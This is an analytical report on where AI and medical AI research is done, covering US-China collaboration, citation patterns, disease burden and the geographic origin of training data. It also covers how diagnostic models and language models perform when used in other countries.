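Gallo and colleagues' collaboration data end just as growth in AI papers co-written by US and Chinese researchers was stalling. ETO puts the increase from 2020 to 2021 at about 3%. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* quotes an edition of the AI Index that puts it at 2.1%, the smallest since 2010.

Later figures for AI alone are scarce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI papers in Web of Science from 2000 to 2025. They date the peak of international collaboration to 2017–2021 and call the years since a "strategic bifurcation". Like Gallo and colleagues, they see a split under way, but they put its start much later. Gallo and colleagues may be describing a slow decline relative to size, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a recent break in established partnerships.

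Knight counted 134 papers by US-Chinese teams among 4,497 NeurIPS papers in 2024, and 141 among 5,290 in 2025. Their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The conference study reports a much larger fall in machine learning, where only 5% of co-author pairs crossed a border in 2020–2024. It attributes the fall to worsening relations between the United States and China, but that can't be the main cause, because collaboration between the two countries makes up only about 8% of international collaboration in machine learning. Missing affiliations in OpenAlex, the study's source for authors' countries, seem a more likely explanation.

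The decline is clearer across science and technology as a whole. ASPI finds that US-Chinese collaboration in the 74 technologies it tracks peaked in 2019. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and now take part in slightly more than a quarter. Scientific American reports that 26.6% of China's papers across all sciences, about 110,000, had foreign co-authors in 2018, and that this share had dropped by 7.2% by 2023. If that means percentage points, the number of such papers still grew to about 147,000, because China's total output almost doubled.

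International collaboration is still common in AI research. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports on a survey of 118,000 AI papers from the start of 2025 to March 2026, of which 29.9% were international collaborations.

The rules on research collaboration between the US and China may soon tighten. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that NeurIPS announced in March that it would not review papers from institutions under American sanctions. Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026) describes a bill, introduced by members of the US Congress in May, that would bar researchers from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions, including on co-authored papers, shared data and joint supervision of students. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reports critics'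 warnings that a separate government proposal could bring the two countries close to a complete break in research. Both newspapers are Chinese state media with an interest in the outcome, and neither the bill nor the proposal was in force when they wrote.

Some evidence suggests that such pressure works. AlShebli and colleagues cite a study by Jia and colleagues, who found that US-Chinese collaboration in the life sciences fell markedly after the US National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists in 2018. Scientists told Jia's team that the investigations had made them reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions.

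## Who does medical AI research and which illnesses it studies

The United States and China also lead medical AI research, together producing about 44% of the papers. Schmallenbach, Bärnighausen and Lerchenmueller (2024) calculated this share in *The global geography of artificial intelligence in life science research*, using 397,967 papers published from 2000 to 2022. They found 374,501 journal articles in PubMed and 23,466 conference papers in OpenAlex by searching titles and abstracts for 214 AI terms.

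The researchers counted papers by lead author, which they took to be the last-named author, or the first-named if the last one's country was missing. Using the first author throughout would have changed little, because the first and last authors worked in the same country on about 90% of the papers. Missing data are also a small problem, since the researchers found a country for 95% of the papers they collected, whereas the AI Index has one for only 61% of its credits.

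The life sciences include a good deal of biology that is never applied to patients, and only about a fifth of the papers are clinical research. But the United States and China account for about 45% of those clinical papers, so the broad definition doesn't seem to distort their position.

| Country | Papers, 2000–2022 | Share | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 101,195 | 25.4% | 0.0647 |
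| China | 73,129 | 18.4% | 0.0338 |
| Britain | 21,215 | 5.3% | 0.0028 |
| Germany | 18,759 | 4.7% | 0.0022 |
| Japan | 15,263 | 3.8% | 0.0015 |
| Canada | 12,578 | 3.2% | 0.0010 |
| India | 12,560 | 3.2% | 0.0010 |
| South Korea | 12,264 | 3.1% | 0.0009 |
| All eight | 266,963 | 67.1% | 0.1079 |

These eight totals are enough to estimate the effective number of countries, which is one divided by the sum of all the squared shares. If the remaining countries added nothing to the sum, the result would be

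1 ÷ 0.1079 ≈ 9.3

The remaining countries hold 32.9% of the papers, and none of them has a larger share than South Korea. They can therefore add at most 0.329 × 0.0308 ≈ 0.0101, which gives

1 ÷ 0.1180 ≈ 8.5

Medical AI research from 2000 to 2022 was about as concentrated as if nine countries had shared it equally. In Hung's data, this effective number of countries is between 6.4 and 14.5 for AI as a whole, so medicine is not unusual.

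The 23-year total, however, makes output look more evenly divided among countries than it was in a typical year. If one country wrote all 100 papers in one year and another wrote all 100 in the next, the total would show two equal producers, although each year had only one. The leader did change in these data, when China first published more papers than the United States in 2020.

### Journals, citations and bias

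To compare quality, Schmallenbach and colleagues counted the papers published in a field's top three journals or at conferences with the highest expert rating. About 10% of papers from North America, Europe and Oceania appear in these outlets, compared with about 5% of those from Asia, Latin America and Africa. Europe's share has been falling, while Asia's has been rising.

North American papers receive 40% more citations than Asian papers of the same year. Papers from Oceania receive 26% more than Asian papers, European papers 20% more and African papers 10% more, while Latin American papers receive fewer. When only citations from clinical research are counted, North American papers receive 55% more than Asian papers.

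The researchers then compared papers within the same outlet by controlling for each of more than 9,000 journals and conferences. The differences between regions disappeared, except for Africa and Latin America. The researchers conclude that the citation gap reflects the quality of the research, and that scientists mostly cite work regardless of where it comes from.

This conclusion depends on researchers everywhere having an equal chance of getting equally good work into the leading journals. Suppose North American and Asian papers are equally good. A widely read journal brings each paper 30 citations, and a little-read one brings 10. North American authors get half their papers into the first journal, but Asian authors get only a fifth of theirs in. The average paper then receives

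North America: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 citations

Asia: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 citations

North American papers get 43% more citations without being any better, but there is no gap within each journal. Controlling for journal hides the bias, because the bias affects which journal a paper appears in. Real data would look the same if the North American papers were better, so this analysis can't distinguish bias from quality.

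Equal citations within a journal can hide a second bias. If editors demand more of Asian papers before accepting them, the accepted ones will be better than the journal's average, and readers who cite them only as often as the rest are undervaluing them. The quality measure is also partly circular, because it is used to explain citations but its journal ranking uses the impact factor, which is the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles.

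The top journals can't account for the whole citation gap. If 10% of North American papers and 5% of Asian papers appeared in those journals, and nothing else affected citations, the average paper there would need about 14 times as many citations as the average paper elsewhere to produce a 40% gap. Much of the difference must therefore arise among the thousands of ordinary journals.

Schmallenbach and colleagues acknowledge that access to journals may be unequal, partly because not everyone is comfortable writing in English. Wu and colleagues found that, across all the sciences, other countries cite Chinese papers less than expected, which also makes it hard to assume that citations are unbiased. A better test would compare citations among papers that received similar ratings from reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names or countries.

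### International teams and the case of Kenya

Papers with authors in more than one country receive 21% more citations from life science papers and 7% more from clinical papers than single-country papers do. They are also 35% more likely to appear in a high-ranking outlet. The citation figures are adjusted for the lead author's country, team size and year. As with US-Chinese papers, part of the advantage may come from researchers choosing their best ideas for joint work.

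The share of papers with authors from more than one country has stayed just under 20%. African lead authors have a foreign co-author on 36% of their papers, compared with 18% for North American lead authors and 16% for Asian ones.

Kenya is the study's main example of a country that does well through collaboration. Lead authors there have foreign co-authors on a little over 40% of all their papers, but on two-thirds of those in high-ranking outlets. These two figures allow a comparison of the chances of each kind of paper:

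(2/3 ÷ 0.40) ÷ (1/3 ÷ 0.60) = 3

A Kenyan paper with foreign co-authors was up to three times as likely to reach a high-ranking outlet as one written entirely in Kenya, far more than the worldwide advantage of 35%. Foreign partners may bring money, data and skills that improve the work. They may also bring experience with the journals or a name that editors recognise, and in that case Kenya's gap would be evidence of unequal access. In South Africa, only a third of the papers in high-ranking outlets have foreign co-authors, so researchers in an African country can also reach these outlets largely without foreign partners.

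Counting papers by lead author understates Kenya's contribution, because a paper whose lead author works in London counts as British even if Kenyan doctors collected all the data.

### A later date for China's lead, and the link with national income

Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine*, found only 29,192 papers for 1969 to 2022. They searched the medical categories of Web of Science for papers with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" or "AI" in the title, which leaves out a paper that mentions only a neural network. By whole counting, the United States had 9,707 papers and China 7,410. Since 1,054 of these were joint, one or both countries took part in

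9,707 + 7,410 − 1,054 = 16,063 papers,

or 55% of those with a known country.

In these data China passes the United States in 2022, two years later than in the larger study. The counting method probably explains part of the difference. Whole counting gives each country full credit for a shared paper, which favours the United States because about 45% of its papers have a foreign co-author, compared with 26% of China's. Without international papers, China is slightly ahead over the whole period, with 5,455 papers to about 5,330.

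Klingelhöfer and colleagues also tracked countries' output in five-year periods. The United States was far ahead until the 2000s, when China gradually began to catch up. The early periods contain too few papers to show reliably when smaller countries entered the field. The total number of papers per year first reached 100 in 2014, then rose from 435 in 2017 to 9,218 in 2022, which is nearly a third of the collection.

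The study reports that gross domestic product (GDP) accounts for 97% of the variation in the number of papers among countries with more than 100 papers. This figure is less informative than it sounds because total GDP mostly reflects a country's size, and the United States and China are so much larger than the rest on both measures that a straight line would fit well almost regardless of the smaller countries' values. A score for national innovation, which depends much less on size, accounts for only 20% of the variation.

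The ranking changes when papers are divided by GDP. Cyprus leads with 16.6 papers per $10 billion, followed by Jordan with 12.4 and Iran with 11.6. The United States and China both have about 4, assuming 2021 GDPs of roughly $23 trillion and $18 trillion. Countries that are not rich can therefore do medical AI research, at least in small amounts. Ethiopia, Egypt, Bangladesh and Pakistan also publish more than their innovation scores would predict, but 90% of Ethiopia's papers have foreign co-authors, so they are weak evidence of what its institutions could do without partners.

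### Counts since 2022

ETO, which covers medical AI as a whole, attributes 21% of English-language papers from 2019 to 2024 to the United States and 15% each to China and India. India's share is much higher than the 3.2% reported by Schmallenbach and colleagues. Their period includes many years before India's rise, and they rely mainly on PubMed, which misses much of the engineering literature. Klingelhöfer and colleagues found that Indian medical AI research leans towards engineering and mathematics.

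India's output grew by 387% between 2019 and 2024, China's by 267% and the United States' by 129%. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, the United States published about 9,400 papers in 2024, India 8,800 and China 8,300. China trails both by this count, but ETO's corpus undercounts Chinese work. Indian papers receive 12 citations on average, compared with 22 for Chinese papers, 29 for American and 35 for British.

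An older type of count is still useful as a check. *Evolution of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Xie, Zhai and Lu, 2025) collected 22,950 papers from 1993 to 2023 and assigned them to countries by corresponding author, the one who handles letters about a paper. It also credits the United States with 28,663 papers, more than the whole collection holds, so that figure must count authors. The collection includes some irrelevant work. One of its most-cited articles is about how long rolling bearings last, and was probably included because engineers speak of the "health" of a machine.

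The newest figures cover only large language models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found 11,628 records in PubMed from January 2023 to June 2026. The quarterly count rose from 52 in the first quarter of that period to 2,346 in the last. *Mapping the generative era* covers 2,226 papers up to 2025. Their authors came from 105 countries and regions, but only seven countries had more than 100 papers each.

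| Source | Years | Country assigned by | US | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schmallenbach and colleagues | 2000–2022 | Lead author | 25% | 18% |
| Klingelhöfer and colleagues | 1969–2022 | Any author | 33% | 25% |
| Xie and colleagues | 1993–2023 | Corresponding author | 28% | 16% |
| ETO | 2019–2024 | Any author | 21% | 15% |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues (language models) | 2023–June 2026 | First affiliation | 26% | 18% |
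| *Mapping the generative era* (language models) | To 2025 | Any author, apparently | 43% | 14% |

The United States is ahead in every row, although China has led in some recent years. The papers on language models are all new, so the American lead there can't come from earlier output. ChatGPT and most of the other early chatbots were American, and researchers in the United States could use them from the start. Publishing in English also makes a paper more likely to turn up in a PubMed search. Turkey is fourth in *Mapping the generative era* with 201 papers, just behind Germany, which suggests that testing a chatbot on medical questions costs much less than training an imaging model.

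Sub-Saharan Africa contributed 43 of the 11,628 language-model records, or 0.4%. Cheap tools alone have not brought the region in.

### Who runs the trials

Most medical AI papers report how a model performed on stored data. Fewer describe trials, and which places lead in trials depends on the register. *Beyond the Growth* (Kwon, 2025) found 596 AI trials up to June 2025 on the World Health Organization (WHO) platform, which combines more than 20 registers. China had 35.6% of the national participations and the United States 8.5%. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) found 8,532 AI trials up to April 2026 on the American register ClinicalTrials.gov. Western Europe had 33%, North America 27% and East Asia 21%.

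Many Chinese trials appear only in China's own register, which the WHO platform includes and ClinicalTrials.gov does not. This is much of the reason the counts rank countries differently. Their totals differ mainly because they define AI trials differently. Kwon accepted a trial only if AI was central to the treatment or test. Rokach also included studies that use AI to analyse patient data, and classed 38% of his trials as tests on past records. *China's Medical AI Pipeline Dwarfs the US* reports Elemento's own search of the WHO data, which found 802 new Chinese trials and 123 American ones in 2025. That Chinese figure alone exceeds Kwon's entire total, so Elemento's search must have been much broader, but both found that China leads.

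Of the three main regions, North America publishes the most research on language models in medicine but tests them the least rigorously. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 1.5% of North American records used a randomised, controlled or prospective design, compared with 3.7% in East Asia and 3.9% in Europe. These shares amount to about 50 studies in North America and about 100 in each of the other two regions.

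Africa has 2.2% of the trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, South America 1.5% and South Asia 1.0%. India ranks low on trials, although it accounts for 15% of the papers in ETO's data.

### Why imaging and cancer get so much attention

Klingelhöfer and colleagues sorted the words in paper titles by medical field. Of the words they could assign, 21% concerned imaging and 15% cancer, followed by health care and public health at 7% and cardiology at 5%. Obstetrics, gynaecology and newborn care together made up 1.5%. Imaging is also the most common type of data in trials, at 29% of Rokach's total.

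Scans suit AI because hospitals store them digitally in standard formats, often with a radiologist's report that can serve as the correct answer. Cancer care produces many scans and tissue slides. Rokach argues that AI research concentrates where data are easiest to obtain, and that specialties with scattered or inconsistent records are studied less.

Siemens, GE and Philips, which all make scanners, publish more medical AI papers than any other companies in Klingelhöfer and colleagues' data, whereas Google leads among companies in AI generally. Companies write only a small part of the medical AI literature, though. Siemens has 285 papers, compared with 1,171 from Harvard University.

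Imaging's share of the research is a poor guide to which illnesses researchers study, because a radiology paper may concern a tumour, a broken hip or pneumonia. Cancer's share depends on the measure. It is 15% by title words, 15% to 20% in the two sets of trials, and 7% by the number of papers in oncology journals, which misses cancer papers in radiology journals. Specialty counts can also be badly wrong. Rokach puts almost a quarter of all AI trials in ear, nose and throat medicine, which is hard to believe, and Kwon has no such category among his largest.

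### Research compared with the burden of disease

Disease burden is usually measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The international Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which publishes *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries*, estimates DALYs for each disease and country. Cancer accounts for roughly a tenth of the world total, so medical AI may give it somewhat more attention than its burden alone justifies. Cardiovascular disease causes more DALYs than cancer, but terms for it appear only a third as often in paper titles.

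*Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) linked 8.6 million papers from health research in general, published from 1999 to 2021, to 16 groups of diseases. It compared each group's share of papers with its share of disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Cancer, neurological disorders and digestive diseases had more research than their burden would suggest, while cardiovascular disease, respiratory infections, and maternal and neonatal disorders had less.

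The emphasis on cancer therefore long predates the boom in medical AI, which may simply have continued it. It is unknown whether AI has made the imbalance better or worse. The AI study and this one share some researchers and both use PubMed, so it should be possible to match their papers, which would answer the question directly.

The gap between research and disease burden halved from 1999 to 2019, mainly because infections declined, while research topics hardly changed. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues recalculated the gap with each disease's share of research fixed at its 1999 level, and it fell almost exactly as it had in reality. When they fixed the burden instead, the gap did not fall at all. During the pandemic, however, respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3% of papers in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in 2020 and 2021, so research topics can change quickly when funders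 want them to.

The disease burden also differs greatly by region. In sub-Saharan Africa, four groups of conditions caused more than half of it in 2019: respiratory infections and tuberculosis, intestinal infections, maternal and neonatal disorders, and nutritional deficiencies. They seem to get little attention in medical AI research. Infectious diseases make up 1.5% of the AI trials in both Kwon's and Rokach's data, whereas respiratory infections and tuberculosis alone caused about 8% of global DALYs in 2019. Some trials on tuberculosis and pneumonia are probably filed under lung medicine, which makes up another 7.7% of Kwon's trials, so the true gap is smaller.

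Poorer countries need research on non-communicable diseases as well as infections. WHO's *Global Health Estimates 2021* (2024) show that disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) lost to communicable diseases such as HIV and diarrhoea have dropped by more than half since 2000, while those lost to diabetes and Alzheimer's disease have more than doubled. Non-communicable diseases now account for 59.5% of DALYs worldwide, according to *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*. Central and Southern Asia had the largest increase in the burden of cardiovascular disease, and research there has not kept up. Better AI models for heart disease would therefore be useful there as well as in richer countries.

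Research funding should not match disease burden exactly. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* points out that a strictly proportional budget would put 2% to 3% of health research money into road injuries and about 1% into violence, even though other policies may do more to reduce both. The objection is even stronger for AI, because a model helps only where better prediction or diagnosis would change what happens to the patient. Clean water, for example, prevents most severe diarrhoea without AI. When a disease gets little research relative to its DALYs, that is a reason to ask why, but the gap will sometimes be justified.

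#### Africa and Latin America

According to Schmallenbach and colleagues, Africa and Latin America produce less than 5% of the papers but have more than a quarter of the world's people and more than half of its disease burden. The last figure is almost certainly too high. They cite a GBD paper on disease in 1990 to 2015 that estimates years lived with disability, a measure that leaves out early death. And if a quarter of the world's people had half of the burden, each of them would on average lose three times as many healthy years as a person elsewhere:

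(50% ÷ 25%) ÷ (50% ÷ 75%) = 3

Latin America can't be close to that, since people there live slightly longer than the world average. Suppose Latin Americans, about 8% of the world's population, lose healthy years at the average rate, and Africans, about 18%, lose them at one and a half times that rate. The two regions then have

8% × 1 + 18% × 1.5 = 35%

of the burden. This is a rough estimate and not a GBD figure, but about a third is much more plausible than over half. The imbalance is still very large, as the regions' share of the burden would be about seven times their share of the papers.

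### Whether it matters who does the research

It would matter less which countries did medical AI research if they all studied the same illnesses. Schmallenbach and colleagues found some evidence that they do when they compared the 40 most common topics across the 40 most productive countries. Computer vision, neuroscience, radiology and surgery were prominent almost everywhere, and few countries specialised.

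But those 40 countries produce 96% of the papers, so the comparison leaves out most of the countries whose needs are in doubt. The topics are also so broad that "internal medicine" could cover both heart failure and malaria. And if all the large producers concentrate on the same few topics, that similarity may be why other illnesses get little attention.

Countries differ more when the topic is a single disease. *The intersection of artificial intelligence and lung nodule research* found that China took part in 50.5% of AI papers on lung nodules (small spots on a scan that may be early cancer) and India in 9.6%. For tuberculosis, *Global Research Trends and Insights on AI Usage in Tuberculosis* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts China's share at 23% and India's at 18%. India has far more tuberculosis than China, so we would expect its larger share here if researchers respond to the illnesses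 around them. In health research generally, sub-Saharan Africa was the only region to increase the share of its work on the four disease groups that burden it most. More African research would probably shift which topics are studied somewhat, though nobody has measured the size of this effect for AI.

### Tuberculosis and the chest X-ray

Tuberculosis is also the best example of AI research from richer countries serving poorer ones. It killed more than a million people in 2023, and many places where it is common have few radiologists. Software can score a digital chest X-ray for how likely the person is to have the disease. A screening programme chooses a cut-off, and people who score above it get a laboratory test. In 2021 the WHO recommended such software as an alternative to a human reader when screening people aged 15 or older.

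Researchers in the United States have contributed to 346 of 1,300 AI papers on tuberculosis, more than those in any other country, although the United States has only about 10,000 new cases a year, or 2.9 per 100,000 people. India has 2.8 million new cases a year, or 195 per 100,000, and 228 papers. South Africa has 468 per 100,000 and 80 papers. He and colleagues see these figures as a mismatch between research and need, but they also show that a country can do useful work on a disease that is rare there. One of the field's most-cited papers, which showed in 2017 that neural networks could recognise tuberculosis on X-rays, has an American lead author.

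However, the high-burden countries are much more involved in this research than in medical AI research generally. The University of Cape Town has published more of these papers than any other institution, and India ranks second in citations. The software's success is therefore weak evidence that poorer countries would do just as well without taking part in the research.

Tuberculosis also had an unusual advantage because hospitals in rich countries take huge numbers of chest X-rays to look for pneumonia, cancer and other conditions. Researchers there already had images, methods and customers for closely related software, and could adapt all this to tuberculosis at little extra cost. Researchers studying malnutrition or complications of childbirth have no similarly related work to adapt from the hospitals where most medical AI research takes place. He and colleagues find that even tuberculosis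 research concentrates on the lungs, with much less on the disease in other parts of the body.

There is less evidence that patients benefit than the WHO's recommendation might suggest. He and colleagues found far more papers on technical performance than on use in clinics. The software's accuracy may also vary with the patients and X-ray machines. Software that reads X-rays removes one bottleneck in places without radiologists, but the people it flags still need a laboratory test and, if it is positive, months of treatment.

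## Whose patients are in the data and what happens when a model is used elsewhere

Researchers usually build medical AI from the patient records that are easiest to get, often those of a nearby hospital. The model learns whatever is typical of those records, such as the make of scanner, how common and how advanced the disease is, and how local doctors label it. In a country where these differ, the model may make more mistakes, which may harm patients if clinicians act on them. This is the main argument that it matters where medical AI research happens.

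Researchers have often counted where the data come from, and have sometimes tested a model in a country that supplied none of its training data. Very few have checked what happened to patients, and those few asked whether AI improved care, not whether foreign data made the AI worse.

### Where the patients come from

Many research groups download a public dataset instead of using local records, so the same few collections appear in research from many places. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging*, point out that most health institutions hold tens of thousands to tens of millions of scans, but that approvals, fees, awkward file formats and missing diagnoses often keep researchers from using them.

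A country's share of authors can differ a lot from its share of data. Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022) measured both for 2019 in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*. They trained a classifier to pick out 7,314 clinical AI papers in PubMed, then checked by hand where the data came from in 600 of them. The source was clear in 505.

| Country | Share of databases | Share of authors |
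| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 40.8% | 18.4% |
| China | 13.7% | 24.0% |
| Britain | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Germany | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Japan | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| India | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The United States' share of the databases was more than twice its share of the authors, while China's was little more than half, so many researchers outside the United States were probably working with American data. Part of the gap comes from counting every author, which gives large teams more weight. By lead author, the United States accounts for about 25% of medical AI papers from 2000 to 2022, still far below its 41% share of the databases.

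The 41% figure is inexact. Celi and colleagues drew two random samples of 300 papers, and the American share was 48.8% in one and 32.7% in the other. Chance would very rarely produce such a difference, so the labelling probably differed between the samples. One sample also lists four databases as North Korean that are presumably South Korean. But even the lower American figure is well above the country's share of authors. Africa supplied two of the 505 databases, one from Zambia and one from South Africa.

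American data also cover only part of the United States. *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) covers 56 studies that used American patients. Thirty-four states had no patient cohort in any of these studies.

Khan and colleagues searched for every public dataset of eye images and found 140, of which they could freely download 94. Europe supplied 34 of these, Asia 25, North America 16, North Africa and the Middle East nine, South America two and sub-Saharan Africa one. Three datasets held more than half of the roughly 508,000 images, so counting datasets gives only a rough idea of whose eyes the models are trained on. It is also hard to tell who the patients were, because 74% of the datasets gave no information on age, sex or ethnicity, even in aggregate.

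The same problem is more serious for skin images, because skin colour affects how a disease looks. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen et al., 2022) found more than 100,000 images in open datasets, but only 2,436 had a recorded skin type, and 11 of those showed brown or black skin.

#### Newer audits

These audits describe data from several years ago. More recent ones find much more Chinese data but still very little from poor countries.

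*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, published in March 2026, covers 171 studies of medical AI in clinical use. Of the 164 groups of patients that came from a single country, 47 were Chinese and 31 American. High-income countries supplied 62% of the groups, upper-middle-income countries 33%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries none. Most of the upper-middle-income groups came from China, which supplied 47 of the 54. All the other countries in that category, such as Brazil and South Africa, supplied about seven between them.

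The same thing happens with commercial products. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* collected the 192 datasets that researchers had used to test eye-imaging software on sale in Europe, Australia and the United States. A quarter of them, 48, came from low- and middle-income countries, but 27 of those were from China and 15 from India, leaving six from all the others.

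China also comes first in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, an audit of 390 clinical AI studies. Together with Taiwan and Hong Kong, it accounts for 32% of the models, compared with 22% for the European Union and 18% for the United States. India and Pakistan together account for 2%, although about a fifth of the world's people live there. About 84% of the studies gave no ethnic breakdown of their patients, compared with 44% of the American studies.

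About three quarters of public abdominal CT datasets come from the United States, Canada and Europe, and only 9% from China, according to *State of abdominal CT datasets*. One possible reason for China's small share is that Chinese hospitals let local researchers use their scans but seldom put them online for others. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2023 review of 110 MRI datasets that found none from low- and middle-income countries. This is surprising because China is in that group, and the reviewers may have defined the group differently.

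#### Data for language models

Language models are harder to audit because the developers of the largest ones no longer disclose their training data. Auditors can still count the datasets that researchers use to adapt and test the models.

*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* covers 30 studies of models that summarise medical records. Nineteen used American records and three used Chinese ones, and 26 of the 30 used English. Half drew on intensive care, perhaps because of MIMIC, a widely used free collection of American intensive care records. According to *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, the X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR has been about as important for models that combine images and text as ImageNet was for general image recognition. MIMIC-CXR comes from a single American centre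 and includes only adults.

Most of the test questions are in English as well. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) found English in 45 of 56 medical benchmarks and Chinese in 17, while languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Portuguese each appeared in only two to six. *InclusionMed* (2026), which had audited 388 benchmarks by November 2026, found that 88% included English. American institutions had made 37% of the 388 and Chinese institutions 32%.

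These figures show only who made the tests, and an American team can write questions about Kenyan patients. But the InclusionMed project, which aims to make medical AI serve people worldwide, has largely American material in its index. One of its five benchmarks covers the administration of American health care, including insurers' approval of treatments. Another uses published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston.

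Less is known about the general text and recordings that large models first learn from. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) quotes an audit by Longpre and colleagues, who found that organisations in Africa and South America had created less than 0.2% of the material in public AI training datasets. The audit also found no significant improvement in geographical coverage since 2013. Again, the figure is based on who made the datasets, and organisations elsewhere may have collected African or South American material.

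### The same test where the disease is rarer

A model can do worse in a new place even if it reads every scan as well as before. Its sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose a model scores 90% on both, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 people.

| | Clinic where 10% have the disease | Clinic where 1% have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
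| People with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| People without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 90 ÷ 180 = 50% | 9 ÷ 108 ≈ 8% |

In general, if a fraction *p* of the people have the disease,

share of positives that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

In the second clinic, 99 of the 108 people with a positive result are healthy. If each of them needs a biopsy or a long trip to a specialist, the model may do more harm than good there. For half of its positive results to be correct again, the model's specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1%.

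Moving the model to a place where the disease is more common has the opposite effect. If 30% of people have the disease, 79% of positive results are right, but one in 22 negative results is wrong, compared with one in 82 when 10% of people have it.

More varied training data would not prevent this, because the arithmetic is the same for every imperfect test, including a doctor's judgement. It is one of the easier problems to correct if the clinic knows roughly how common the disease is. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. In the first clinic the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%. In the second they rise from 1:99 to 9:99, or about 8%. The clinic can report the corrected probability, or raise the cut-off, which means the model flags fewer people but misses more cases.

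Sensitivity and specificity usually change between places too. Patients in an eye hospital tend to have more advanced disease than people at routine screening, and advanced disease is easier to see. A model trained on hospital patients may therefore miss more cases in screening. Of the 94 eye datasets that Khan and colleagues examined, 45 came from hospitals or eye clinics and only five from primary care, which includes screening. This mismatch can arise within a single country.

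### Models tested in other countries

Google's software for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can blind people with diabetes, was an early case. Google had trained it on photographs from the United States and India. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics. During the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Some clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, and slow internet connections caused delays. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes.

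The software later did well in Thailand. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested it on 7,651 patients at nine sites. It detected 91% of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, compared with 85% for retina specialists, and both had a specificity of about 95%. The trouble in the first clinics therefore seems to have come much more from lighting and connections than from any difference between Thai eyes and those in the training data, so training on a more diverse set of well-lit photographs would not have helped.

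The clearest failure comes from Pakistan. For *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians marked the diagnoses, drugs and other medical terms in 200 notes from a large Pakistani hospital network. The researchers took four medical language models that had learned from journal papers, American patient records or both. They trained the models for the task on public datasets of clinical notes, then tested them on the Pakistani notes.

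The models' F1 scores were at least 15% lower on the Pakistani notes than on the public ones, and their scores for answering questions about the notes were at least 35% lower. (The F1 score combines the share of marked terms a model finds with the share of the terms it picks out that are correct.) Further training on local notes raised the F1 scores by 7.5% to 15% and the question-answering scores by 27% to 53%. This training took between one and three hours on a single chip.

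But GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 3% to 17% higher on the Pakistani notes than on the public ones, without any local training. Hasheminasab and colleagues conclude that publicly available language models were unreliable in Pakistan, but this is true only of the four specialised models, which are all very small by today's standards.

Scores on two sets of notes are difficult to compare because one set may be harder. GPT-3.5's result suggests that the Pakistani notes were, if anything, the easier set, so their difficulty probably doesn't explain the specialised models' failure. The scores for answering questions are weaker evidence because they measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Some of the gain from local training may therefore come from learning how Pakistani doctors phrase things.

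#### Languages

General models also seem to carry medical knowledge across languages, at least widely used ones. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* tested OpenAI's later model GPT-4o and the medical model Meditron3 on 4,917 rare disease cases in ten languages. Each model did about equally well in all ten, although most of their training text and most of the medical literature are in English.

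Each of the ten languages makes up at least about 1% of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many models learn from. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested models in 20 languages and found large differences between them, with the worst results in languages that have little text online. The two findings are compatible, because a model may need a certain amount of text in a language before it can use what it has read in English to answer in that language. If so, speakers of many African languages would still get worse answers, and more medical text in English wouldn't help them.

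#### Where no one has looked

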